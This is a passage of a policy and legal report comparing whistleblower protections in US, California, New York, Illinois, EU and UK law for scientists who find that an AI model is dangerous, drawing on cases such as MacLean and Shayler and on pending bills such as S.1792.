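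People who disclose unclassified evidence have much stronger legal protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), the main whistleblower law for civil servants protects disclosures to any audience, including journalists, unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for national defence or foreign affairs. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told *The Washington Post* in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. The government dismissed her, but a federal appeals court agreed that the Act covered disclosures she had made to the newspaper, and she got her job back in 2011.

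### Which law covers whom

American law treats people differently depending on who employs them, even if they hold the same classified document.

| Law | People it covers | What they can report | Who can receive classified evidence | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act, amended in 2012 | Most civil servants, former employees and job applicants | A violation of law, rule or regulation; gross mismanagement; gross waste of funds; abuse of authority; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | The Special Counsel, an inspector general, or an official the agency head has designated; Congress in some cases | The Merit Systems Protection Board can order reinstatement, back pay and damages |
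| Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act (1998) | Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies | An "urgent concern", such as a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity | An inspector general, then the congressional intelligence committees | None in the Act itself |
| Presidential Policy Directive 19 (2012) and later statutes | Intelligence staff and contractors; for reprisals involving a clearance, other people who hold one | Broadly the same as for civil servants | Supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general and the intelligence committees, depending on the reporter's job | Review inside the agency, then a panel of inspectors general that can recommend a remedy |
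| 10 U.S.C. 4701 and 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Employees of federal contractors and grantees, outside intelligence work | A substantial and specific danger, or misconduct involving a contract, grant or federal funds | Specified officials, if they are also cleared to see it | The agency can order reinstatement and compensation; otherwise the employee can sue |

A civil servant needs only a reasonable belief, meaning that a neutral observer who knew the essential facts could reach the same conclusion. She doesn't have to prove that she is right. To decide whether a danger is "substantial and specific", judges consider how likely the harm is, when it might happen and how bad it would be. A report about a model that regularly gives dangerous laboratory help and is due for release next week would be strong on all three factors, unlike a prediction about models that nobody has built yet.

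The wording of the U.S. *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* could still cause trouble for a government evaluator. The test is whether the observer could conclude that "the actions of the Government" are evidence of the danger. An evaluator who reports only that a private company's model is dangerous may therefore have a weaker case than one who reports that her agency ignored the danger.

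An evaluator can report unclassified problems to her boss, but for classified evidence the Act lists only the Special Counsel, inspectors general, designated officials and, within limits, Congress. In 2017, the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 115-342* supported a bill to protect classified disclosures to supervisors, but the Congressional Research Service's 2024 list of recipients still did not include them. She should therefore find out whether her agency head has designated her boss before she shares classified evidence with them.

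The Act protects a classified report to Congress only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. The NSA, which decides which AI models qualify for the government's classified testing process, is an intelligence agency, so a Commerce Department evaluator who wants to report results that the NSA classified would be safer going to an inspector general than to Congress.

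If her managers retaliate, she can complain to the Special Counsel, an independent official who investigates reprisals against civil servants. After 120 days, she can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board herself. She has to show that her report contributed to the punishment, but the agency can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

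### Robert MacLean and the air marshals

In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether an agency can remove this protection by writing its own secrecy rules. In July 2003, the government warned that al Qaeda might hijack passenger planes before the end of the summer. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed all its air marshals, the armed officers who protect flights. A few days later, it texted MacLean, a marshal in Las Vegas, to cancel every overnight mission from the city until early August.

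MacLean thought the cancellations were dangerous and illegal, because federal law required marshals on high-risk flights. His supervisor told him the agency had no money left for hotels. MacLean called the inspector general's office, where an agent said there was "nothing that could be done". He then told an MSNBC reporter about the cancellations. Members of Congress protested, and within 24 hours the TSA put the marshals back on the flights.

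The TSA didn't know who had talked until after MacLean appeared on television in disguise in 2004 to criticise the marshals' dress code. Colleagues recognised his voice, and he admitted the earlier disclosure during the investigation that followed. The agency fired him in April 2006.

TSA regulations banned disclosing details of marshals' deployments, which counted as "sensitive security information". This information wasn't classified, and the agency could share it with people without clearance, such as airport workers. The government argued that MacLean had no protection because the regulations made his disclosure "specifically prohibited by law".

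The court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that Congress had used the phrase "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in the same section but had written only "law" in the exception. He added that if regulations counted, an agency could escape the Act by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. The statute behind the TSA's rules didn't prohibit the disclosure either. It required the agency to ban disclosures that the agency decided would harm transport security, so the ban came from the agency's decision.

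Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented. She agreed that a regulation isn't a "law" in this sense, but she thought Congress had itself banned the disclosure by ordering the TSA to write the rules, since Congress can't be expected to list every sensitive document. She added that Congress could reverse the result by adding a few words to the statute. Her criticism has some force, because MacLean's protection depended on how Congress had phrased an instruction to the TSA rather than on how dangerous his disclosure was.

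The ruling doesn't help anyone who gives properly classified information to the press. The Act has a separate exception for information that an executive order requires officials to keep secret, and Executive Order 13526 is such an order. Roberts wrote that the president could also use an executive order to remove protection from disclosures like MacLean's. The Atomic Energy Act further restricts disclosure of nuclear weapon data. An employee who believes that officials classified a document only to avoid embarrassment could argue that the order didn't really require secrecy, but she would be arguing this after the disclosure, possibly as a criminal defendant.

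The government's AI testers also handle a lot of unclassified material that their agencies treat as confidential. Under *MacLean*, an agency policy alone can't stop a civil servant from telling a reporter that her managers cancelled a test to save money, if she reasonably believes the cancellation created a serious danger. But she couldn't safely hand over the company's scores, because the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, forbids federal employees to disclose companies' secrets without legal authority and probably counts as a specific prohibition.

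### Suppressed research

In the 2012 Act, Congress also protected federal employees who disclose evidence of censorship, which it defined as "any effort to distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information". The Senate committee responsible for the bill had heard that employees might face retaliation for revealing that officials had interfered with scientific work, according to Cause of Action's *From MSPB Watch, an insight into the WPEA*.

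Suppose a government evaluator finds that a model can break into hospital networks, and a political appointee removes the finding from her report. She can disclose the removal if she reasonably believes it is, or will cause, a problem the Act covers, such as a substantial and specific danger. If the evidence is unclassified and no statute prohibits its disclosure, she can take it to the press. If it's classified, she can take it to the Special Counsel, an inspector general or a designated official.

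The condition about harm rules out many complaints. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Scientist Whistleblowing* warns that an employee isn't protected for disagreeing with agency policy unless she reasonably believes that the policy is, or would cause, misconduct of this kind. She would have a weak claim if her managers merely delayed a paper on designing better benchmarks, but might have a stronger one if officials rewrote a warning so that hospitals didn't know to protect themselves.

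The provision doesn't cover the NSA, the other agencies outside the main Act, or the staff of AI companies. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the missing research, so the evaluator could keep her job after exposing the deletion, but her original finding might remain unpublished.

### Intelligence agencies

The 1998 Act lets intelligence staff report to Congress, but only through its intelligence committees (Congressional Research Service, 2005). An employee takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who normally has fourteen days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the committees. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, the employee may contact the committees directly after giving notice and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

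A disagreement over public policy doesn't qualify as an urgent concern. An NSA analyst who believed her agency had set its threshold for dangerous AI models too high would have to show that this was a serious problem in its operations, but her managers could call it a policy choice. The 1998 Act didn't forbid retaliation against anyone who used it.

President Obama tried to fix this in October 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, which prohibited reprisals against intelligence employees who report through approved channels. It also prohibited agencies from taking away someone's security clearance as a reprisal. The second rule matters outside the intelligence agencies too, because an agency can end a cleared scientist's career by removing her access without firing her. Courts normally refuse to review whether a person should have a clearance.

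Congress put much of the directive into law in 2014 and extended protection to intelligence contractors in 2018. An employee who loses her internal appeal can ask three inspectors general to review her case. They can recommend that the agency reinstate or compensate her, but they can't order it to. A civil servant at the Commerce Department can get a binding order from the Merit Systems Protection Board, so she has a stronger remedy than an NSA analyst who reports the same danger.

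### When an AI company's employee is covered

Two similar statutes protect employees of government contractors. One covers contractors for the Defense Department and NASA, and the other, in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, covers contractors for other civilian agencies. Under the Title 41 statute, employees can report to a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, a federal official who oversees the contract, law enforcement, or a court. They can also report to a manager at their own company who is responsible for investigating misconduct. The statute doesn't list journalists as permitted recipients, even for unclassified evidence.

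Roy Woodruff's case shows why the list of protected recipients matters. Woodruff worked at Livermore for the University of California, which ran the lab under a government contract. Under today's law, he could have taken his objections to the X-ray laser claims to the Energy Department's inspector general without his director's approval. But the law wouldn't clearly have protected a letter to Paul Nitze, the arms negotiator Edward Teller had written to, because Nitze had no role in overseeing the contract.

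Whether the scientist with forty transcripts is protected depends largely on what her company has signed. The civilian statute covers an "employee of a contractor" and doesn't require her to work on the government contract herself. It covers reports of mismanagement, abuse of authority and violations of law only if they relate to a federal contract or grant, and reports of waste only if federal funds are involved. It sets no such condition for reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Read literally, it would protect her if her company sold a chatbot to one agency and she warned that agency's inspector general about an unrelated biology model.

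A court might read it less generously. The scientist would have to send her retaliation complaint to the inspector general of the agency "involved", and her employer could argue that no agency was involved in testing the biology model. Her case would be much stronger if the government were buying that model or paying for its evaluation.

Some arrangements between AI companies and the government may not count as contracts. A voluntary agreement to let officials test a model doesn't necessarily involve a purchase or a grant. In 2025, the Defense Department gave OpenAI's subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector, an award worth up to $200 million through an "other transaction" agreement, which avoids many ordinary procurement rules. It's unclear whether the defence statute covers such a deal, or whether a scientist employed by the parent company would count as working for the contractor. She should ask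 a lawyer to check these details before she reports anything.

If the statute does cover her, she has a useful set of rights:

- Her company can't make her waive them in a confidentiality agreement.
- She has three years to complain of retaliation, and the inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate.
- The agency can order the company to reinstate her and pay her costs.
- If the agency refuses, or doesn't decide within 210 days of her complaint, she can sue and ask for a jury.

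None of this gives her a new right to disclose classified information. She can't email a classified transcript to the office of a member of Congress, even if the member is on the list. She has to deliver it through a secure channel to someone who is both on the list and cleared to read it.

The civilian statute also excludes disclosures by an intelligence contractor's employees if they concern an intelligence agency's activities or if the employee discovered the information while working for such an agency. The defence statute has an intelligence exclusion too, according to PolicyRisk's online copy, *Title 10, §4701*. A scientist whose company lends her to the NSA for a classified test would have to rely on the weaker rules for intelligence staff.

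Her secrecy agreement should also state what she can still report. For people outside government who work on intelligence activities, the 2012 Act requires the agreement to state that it doesn't stop them from reporting a substantial violation of law to Congress or authorised officials. The required wording doesn't mention dangers, so it wouldn't help her much if she found a lethal capability but nobody had broken the law.

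### Britain and the European Union

British law gives whistleblowers with classified evidence fewer options. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a member of the intelligence services commits a crime by disclosing any information about security or intelligence without authority, even if the disclosure does no damage. For other officials and government contractors, prosecutors usually have to show that the disclosure was damaging and involved a protected subject such as defence. Contractors could include an AI company's employee who provides testing services to a government department. The maximum sentence for these disclosures is two years in prison, and the Act has no public interest defence.

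David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, gave classified documents to *The Mail on Sunday* in 1997 and accused the service of incompetence. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that he couldn't defend himself by arguing that the public needed to know. The judges decided that this didn't violate his right to free expression because he could have taken his concerns to several senior officials, or asked for permission to publish and challenged an unreasonable refusal in court. A jury convicted him that November, and he received a six-month sentence.

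The court's reasoning depends on those alternatives working. Shayler hadn't tried them, so the judges didn't have to decide what should happen to someone who had used every official channel and been ignored. In 2020, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, recommended a public interest defence and an independent commissioner to investigate such complaints. Parliament replaced Britain's older spying laws in 2023 but left the 1989 Act in force without adding either.

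British employment law protects workers who report a danger to health or safety, even where nobody has broken a rule. But the protection doesn't apply if the worker commits a crime by making the report. An evaluator at the UK's AI Security Institute could be protected if she gave classified test results to an official authorised to receive them. If she gave them to her member of parliament without permission, she might commit an offence and so lose her protection. This part of the law doesn't cover staff of MI5, MI6 or GCHQ.

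The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive leaves national and EU rules on classified information unchanged. An evaluator who reports a breach using classified documents therefore has to check her own country's law, and these laws differ. Ireland, for example, has a separate recipient for disclosures about security, defence and intelligence. Two evaluators on the same European project could have different rights because they work in different countries.

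### From a secret report to a public one

A cleared reader can confirm a finding without disclosing it to the public. In the United States, the Special Counsel has 45 days to decide whether a civil servant's disclosure probably reveals wrongdoing or danger. If the Special Counsel decides it does, the agency head must investigate and normally report back within 60 days. The Special Counsel reviews the agency's report, sends it to the president and the relevant committees of Congress, and publishes whatever secrecy rules allow. The agency investigates itself, but it knows that outsiders will read the result. Congress can also appoint its own experts, as it did with the Drell panel on nuclear weapon safety.

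An insider can make her report easier to publish by separating the classified material from the rest. In August 2019, an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, with most of it in an unclassified letter and the rest in a classified appendix. The inspector general found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after the Justice Department advised that it wasn't legally an "urgent concern". The inspector general told the intelligence committees that the complaint existed, and they demanded it. They received it on 25 September, and the House committee published it the next day with few deletions. An AI evaluator could similarly put her conclusion, sample size and scoring rule in an unclassified letter and the classified questions in an appendix.

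Other reports stay secret until they are no longer useful. In 2002, three former NSA employees and a congressional staff member asked the Defense Department's inspector general to examine Trailblazer, an expensive surveillance programme. They thought the agency had rejected a cheaper and better system. In December 2004, auditors finished a classified report that supported much of their criticism. The public did not get a copy, heavily redacted, until 2011, several years after the NSA had abandoned the programme.

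Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had helped the auditors, later gave information to a newspaper reporter. His earlier cooperation with the inspector general hadn't given him permission to do that. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. He denied giving the reporter anything classified. In 2011, prosecutors dropped the main charges, and he pleaded guilty to a minor computer offence.

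The people who receive these reports can also be fired. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 and removed the Special Counsel the next month. An evaluator whose evidence embarrassed the White House might reasonably wonder how independent their replacements would be.

If one authorised recipient does nothing, as in MacLean's case, the person reporting the evidence can try another. She can also write an unclassified account and submit it for prepublication review. But no American statute sets a date after which she may give the classified pages to a journalist.

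## Reporting a company's confidential evidence to authorities

Proprietary evidence is easier to report than classified evidence, because an official doesn't need a clearance to read it. Suppose none of the forty transcripts is classified, and the scientist wants to send them to a government agency. Her employer could sue her for disclosing its secrets and could also dismiss her. American law treats these separately, so she may have a defence against one but not the other.

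### The trade secret immunity

Congress dealt with the lawsuits in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. According to the law firm Troutman, the drafters added an immunity late in the process so that employers couldn't "bully" whistleblowers by threatening to sue them. It is now section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, in the chapter on trade secrets. Under this section, nobody can hold the scientist liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret if she does so:

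- in confidence;
- to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer; and
- solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

She can also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal, which keeps it out of the public record.

The official can work for any agency, so the person reporting doesn't need to find one that regulates AI. But the section doesn't mention foreign officials, and it may not cover a report to the European Commission or a British regulator.

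A lawyer is usually the best first recipient, because he can read the transcripts and advise the scientist before she contacts the government. *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* (Grimes) describes a dismissed manager who had kept company secrets and disclosed some to her attorney under a court order, and the court granted her immunity. In an earlier case, *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee had taken documents from an insurance company and given them to his lawyer. The judge refused to dismiss the company's lawsuit at the start, because he couldn't yet tell whether the employee had met the conditions for immunity, and ordered the employee to hand over the documents. The scientist might likewise have to prove her purpose after her employer had sued.

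The immunity applies only to trade secret law, so the company could still accuse her of breaching her confidentiality agreement. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement against a report to the government, but the statute doesn't guarantee that. The statute also doesn't excuse unlawful access, such as breaking into a folder she had no right to open.

Employers must mention the immunity in any confidentiality contract signed or updated since the Act passed, including contracts with consultants. A reference to the company's reporting policy is enough. An employer that doesn't give this notice can still sue, but can't recover punitive damages or its legal fees under the federal act from the employee it failed to notify.

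### Rule 21F-17 and the OpenAI complaint

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation (Debevoise, *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers*, 2026). A company can break the rule by enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to enforce one, to prevent such contact.

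OpenAI employees relied on this rule in a July 2024 complaint. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the employees accused the company of imposing onerous non-disparagement clauses, making staff give up whistleblower awards, and requiring them to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The rule applied to OpenAI even though it was privately held. In 2023, the SEC had fined another private company, Monolith Resources, for making departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

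The complaint also had to connect AI safety with securities law. It argued that a company which breaks its public safety commitments misleads its investors. Wilson and colleagues point out the odd consequence that staff would have no such protection at a company that had never promised to be safe.

The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025. The SEC has since put less effort into enforcing the rule, according to Debevoise, and awarded $60 million to whistleblowers in the 2025 financial year, far less than in earlier years. A successful whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money the government collects if the penalties exceed $1 million.

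Employees who report also risk retaliation, because the two main financial whistleblower laws each protect only some of them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of publicly traded companies, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that their report must concern securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. The Dodd-Frank Act also covers employees of private companies, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells her manager first, as most do, could lose her job before that protection begins.

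### A danger that breaks no law

State law fills some of the gaps between these statutes. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states where employees can challenge a dismissal that violates public policy, but courts have generally required them to identify a specific law that the employer broke. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, lets any employee report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, but it doesn't cover dangers that break no law.

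In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose routine safety evaluation finds that a user could persuade its new model to carry out cyberattacks. These attacks might cripple infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to defeat, releases the model, and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee then confidentially reports the true results to a suitable agency. Bullock and Arnold doubt that she would have any legal recourse if the company fired her.

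The lie about the test results is what a prosecutor could most easily use. The scientist with forty transcripts has no such lie to report, because her managers have told nobody anything false and honestly think she has misread the evidence. If they are wrong, many people could die, but she still couldn't name a "suspected violation of law" for the trade secret immunity, a misled investor for the SEC, or a broken statute for section 1102.5.

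### SB 53's whistleblower sections

California's SB 53, whose whistleblower sections took effect in January 2026, partly closed this gap. It protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluation scientist almost certainly qualifies. An engineer who helped train the model and happened to read the transcripts may not, and an evaluator employed by an outside organisation does not.

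A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. She can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

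- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The scientist needs only reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a danger of fifty people dying, not proof that they would. A model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon could well meet the definition. However, the statute excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from another source, so her managers could argue that the model only repeated a textbook. She would then need evidence that amateurs who have the textbook still fail, which is another reason to have a good comparison group.

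Bullock and Arnold's imaginary employee would have more trouble. Tens of millions of dollars is far below $1 billion, so she would have to show that the attacks could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people. Even then, the cyberattack category covers only a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, so it would exclude attacks in which a hacker directed the model at every step.

A covered employee can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The state's Office of Emergency Services takes incident reports from any member of the public, but it isn't one of these recipients, so an employee who wrote to it only about a danger would risk losing her protection.

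Developers can't use a contract or policy to prevent these reports. But SB 53 doesn't widen the federal trade secret immunity, which still requires a suspected violation of law. The scientist should therefore check whether her company has also broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and bars all developers of these models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If her company skipped a test it had promised in its framework, both laws would support her in reporting the violation and attaching the transcripts as evidence.

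If a company punishes an employee who reported its evidence to authorities, she only has to show that her report contributed to the decision, which is the same burden of proof a federal civil servant has. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. The order remains in force during an appeal. If she wins, a court can make the company pay her legal fees.

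Large developers must run an anonymous channel for internal reports. They must share these reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, but not with anyone a report accuses. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* gives the revenue threshold for a large developer as $500 million a year.

The Attorney General can pass an employee's report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The public is much less likely to see it. From 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly summary of employees' reports, but only with anonymised totals and similar information. Readers might learn, for example, that six people reported a danger, but not which model they were worried about.

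### Was SB 53 narrowed too far?

Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Earlier drafts had also covered some contractors and unpaid advisers. Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) also criticised the final law, but credited it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights.

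SB 53 partly addresses the critics' objection by leaving section 1102.5 in force for everyone, including employees who aren't "covered" but want to report a violation of SB 53. The engineer who read the transcripts could therefore tell a government agency that the company had published a false statement about them. But section 1102.5 wouldn't help him if the company had said nothing false and simply underestimated the danger. The critics are right about those cases, which matter most here.

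### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois also have frontier safety laws, but a scientist there should look first at their general whistleblower statutes. New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, had no whistleblower section when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protected employees, former employees and independent contractors who reported a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

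An older, general New York law lets an employee take such a report to a public body, including a legislator or regulator. She must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer first, but can skip that step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious. This law is better than SB 53 for reporting a hazard because she doesn't have to show that fifty people might be hurt or that assessing the model was her job.

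*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegality. Illinois is another exception. Since January 2025, its Whistleblower Act has protected employees who tell a government agency about what they believe in good faith to be a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. This already covers reports of hazards that break no law, whatever the state's frontier AI law adds.

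### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

An employee's rights shouldn't depend on which office she works in, and federal legislation could fix that. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792, 2025) has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Senator Chuck Grassley. The office of Senator Chris Coons (2025), another sponsor, argued that companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from going to the government, including Congress.

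The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would also protect them if they report a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that what they report is true. They could go to a regulator, law enforcement, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, or a suitable person at the company. The bill doesn't cover reports to journalists.

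An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department hadn't decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. No contract could take these rights away, and a company couldn't force her into private arbitration first.

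The bill borrows the Labor Department procedure from aviation law, where it hasn't always worked well. Wilson and colleagues describe how the department took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, and how another three years passed before lawyers took his testimony. The right to go to court after 180 days should prevent the worst of these delays. Aviation workers have only 90 days to file a complaint. The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit but doesn't clearly state whether the 90-day deadline applies to the complaint that must come first, so a careful employee would file within 90 days.

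A more serious weakness in the bill is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) that an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had responded badly. The scientist's managers could reply that they had read all forty transcripts, held a meeting and changed a filter. A court might need years to decide whether that response was appropriate. Federal civil servants don't face this extra condition, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove it.

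They also found gaps in whom the bill covers and what an employee could recover:

- It leaves out violations of state law, so an employee who reported only a breach of SB 53 couldn't rely on it.
- It defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work. An outside evaluator who tests a model under an unpaid partnership would have no protection against the developer.
- It doesn't mention shares. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity, and courts haven't settled whether "back pay" includes shares an employee hasn't yet received.
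- It doesn't protect the immigration status of employees whose visas depend on the company.

The trade secret problem would also remain. The bill protects any "lawful act" of reporting a danger, but it doesn't amend the federal immunity, which requires a suspected violation of law. A company could argue that giving authorities secret transcripts about a danger that breaks no law wasn't a lawful act. Wilson and colleagues recommend extending the immunity to serious risks to public welfare, which Congress could do with a one-sentence amendment.

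### The bill's progress

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also praised the amendment for covering contractors, although S.1792 already covers independent contractors.

In late September, Grassley tried to speed up passage of S.1792 by asking the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending.

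Congress hadn't finished the defence bill by 1 December, and members were trying to attach limits on chip exports to it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither version passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal. It could return quickly, because Democrats will then control both houses and Coons is a Democrat.

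### Rival federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues considered it a step forward "to an extent" but thought Grassley's bill was stronger. The draft also covered more than his bill. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) lists safety frameworks, outside audits twice a year, penalties of up to $1 million a day, and a three-year ban on state laws that regulate how companies develop models.

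The two representatives later split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. Trahan's office told him that it would also move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. Staff in California could then lose SB 53's protections, unless the final text preserved or matched them. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported that by late November Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws that were less strict.

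Anthropic has drafted a third proposal, but has shared it only privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers to protect whistleblowers, but doesn't give the terms. The draft would also require registered outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours. That duty would help an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill, because she could tell the company that the law required her to report. A scientist employed by the company would still need a separate right to report.

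### The objection about trade secrets

Companies often object that whistleblower laws would let a resentful employee leave with valuable secrets. Bullock and Arnold accept that a law without limits could allow this. An engineer might copy the method for training a new model, call it a safety concern, and take it to a competitor.

Wilson and colleagues argue that a whistleblower often doesn't need to reveal a trade secret, because the finding that a model is dangerous isn't necessarily one, even if the method used to train it is. If officials need confidential evidence, the whistleblower can show it to them privately. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already require companies to give investigators and auditors trade secrets that bear on safety, but let them demand confidentiality agreements in return.

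The answer works well for regulators, who face criminal penalties for leaking business secrets, but less well for Congress. S.1792 would let an employee report to any of its 535 voting members, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. A company could reasonably ask Congress to receive technical secrets through a committee with secure storage, but that argument wouldn't justify keeping the scientist's one-sentence finding from everyone.

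### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells one of the most capable general-purpose models must test it for "systemic risks" and reduce any it finds. Someone who reports that a company ignored a dangerous result is therefore usually also reporting a possible violation of the Act, even if she can't cite a law about the danger itself.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to such reports since 2 August 2026, under Article 87 of the Act. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants, and people who work for a company's suppliers, which could include an outside evaluator. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. She can go to an authority without telling her employer first. If the employer then punishes her, it must prove it had another reason.

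The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it to report anonymously in any official EU language, and can send documents as well as a description. The Office can ask them questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are.

The directive also protects disclosure to the public, which no American statute discussed here does. A whistleblower is protected if she first reported to an authority and it didn't take appropriate action in time, normally within three months, or six in justified cases. She can go public without reporting to an authority first if she reasonably believes the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also do so if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because someone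 might destroy the evidence.

If the scientist meets these conditions, EU law treats her disclosure of trade secrets as lawful as long as she reasonably believes it is necessary to reveal the breach. She might justify publishing her success rate and scoring rule, but she would struggle to justify publishing all forty transcripts if three redacted ones made the same point. She could not reasonably believe it was necessary to publish the laboratory instructions.

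These rights are much weaker for someone in San Francisco. She can send a report through the AI Office's tool, because the AI Act applies to American companies that sell their models in Europe. But she probably couldn't enforce a European country's employment law against her American employer, and the American trade secret immunity doesn't clearly cover reports to a foreign official. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models placed on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

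### The United Kingdom

Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, the scientist can report a danger even if no rule has been broken, as long as she reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is likely to be at risk and that the report is in the public interest. Section 43J makes any agreement void to the extent that it forbids a protected disclosure, which is a report that meets the Act's conditions. So a confidentiality agreement can't stop her from making such a report, though it can still protect her employer's training methods.

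Finding a suitable recipient is harder. She can tell her employer or a lawyer fairly freely. To tell a regulator, she must choose one from an official list and reasonably believe both that the matter falls within its responsibilities and that her allegation is substantially true. The list includes regulators for data protection and workplace safety, but Britain has no single regulator for advanced AI. The AI Security Institute has the right experts, but it tests models and doesn't regulate companies. A report to it would probably have to meet the stricter tests that apply to other recipients, including the press.

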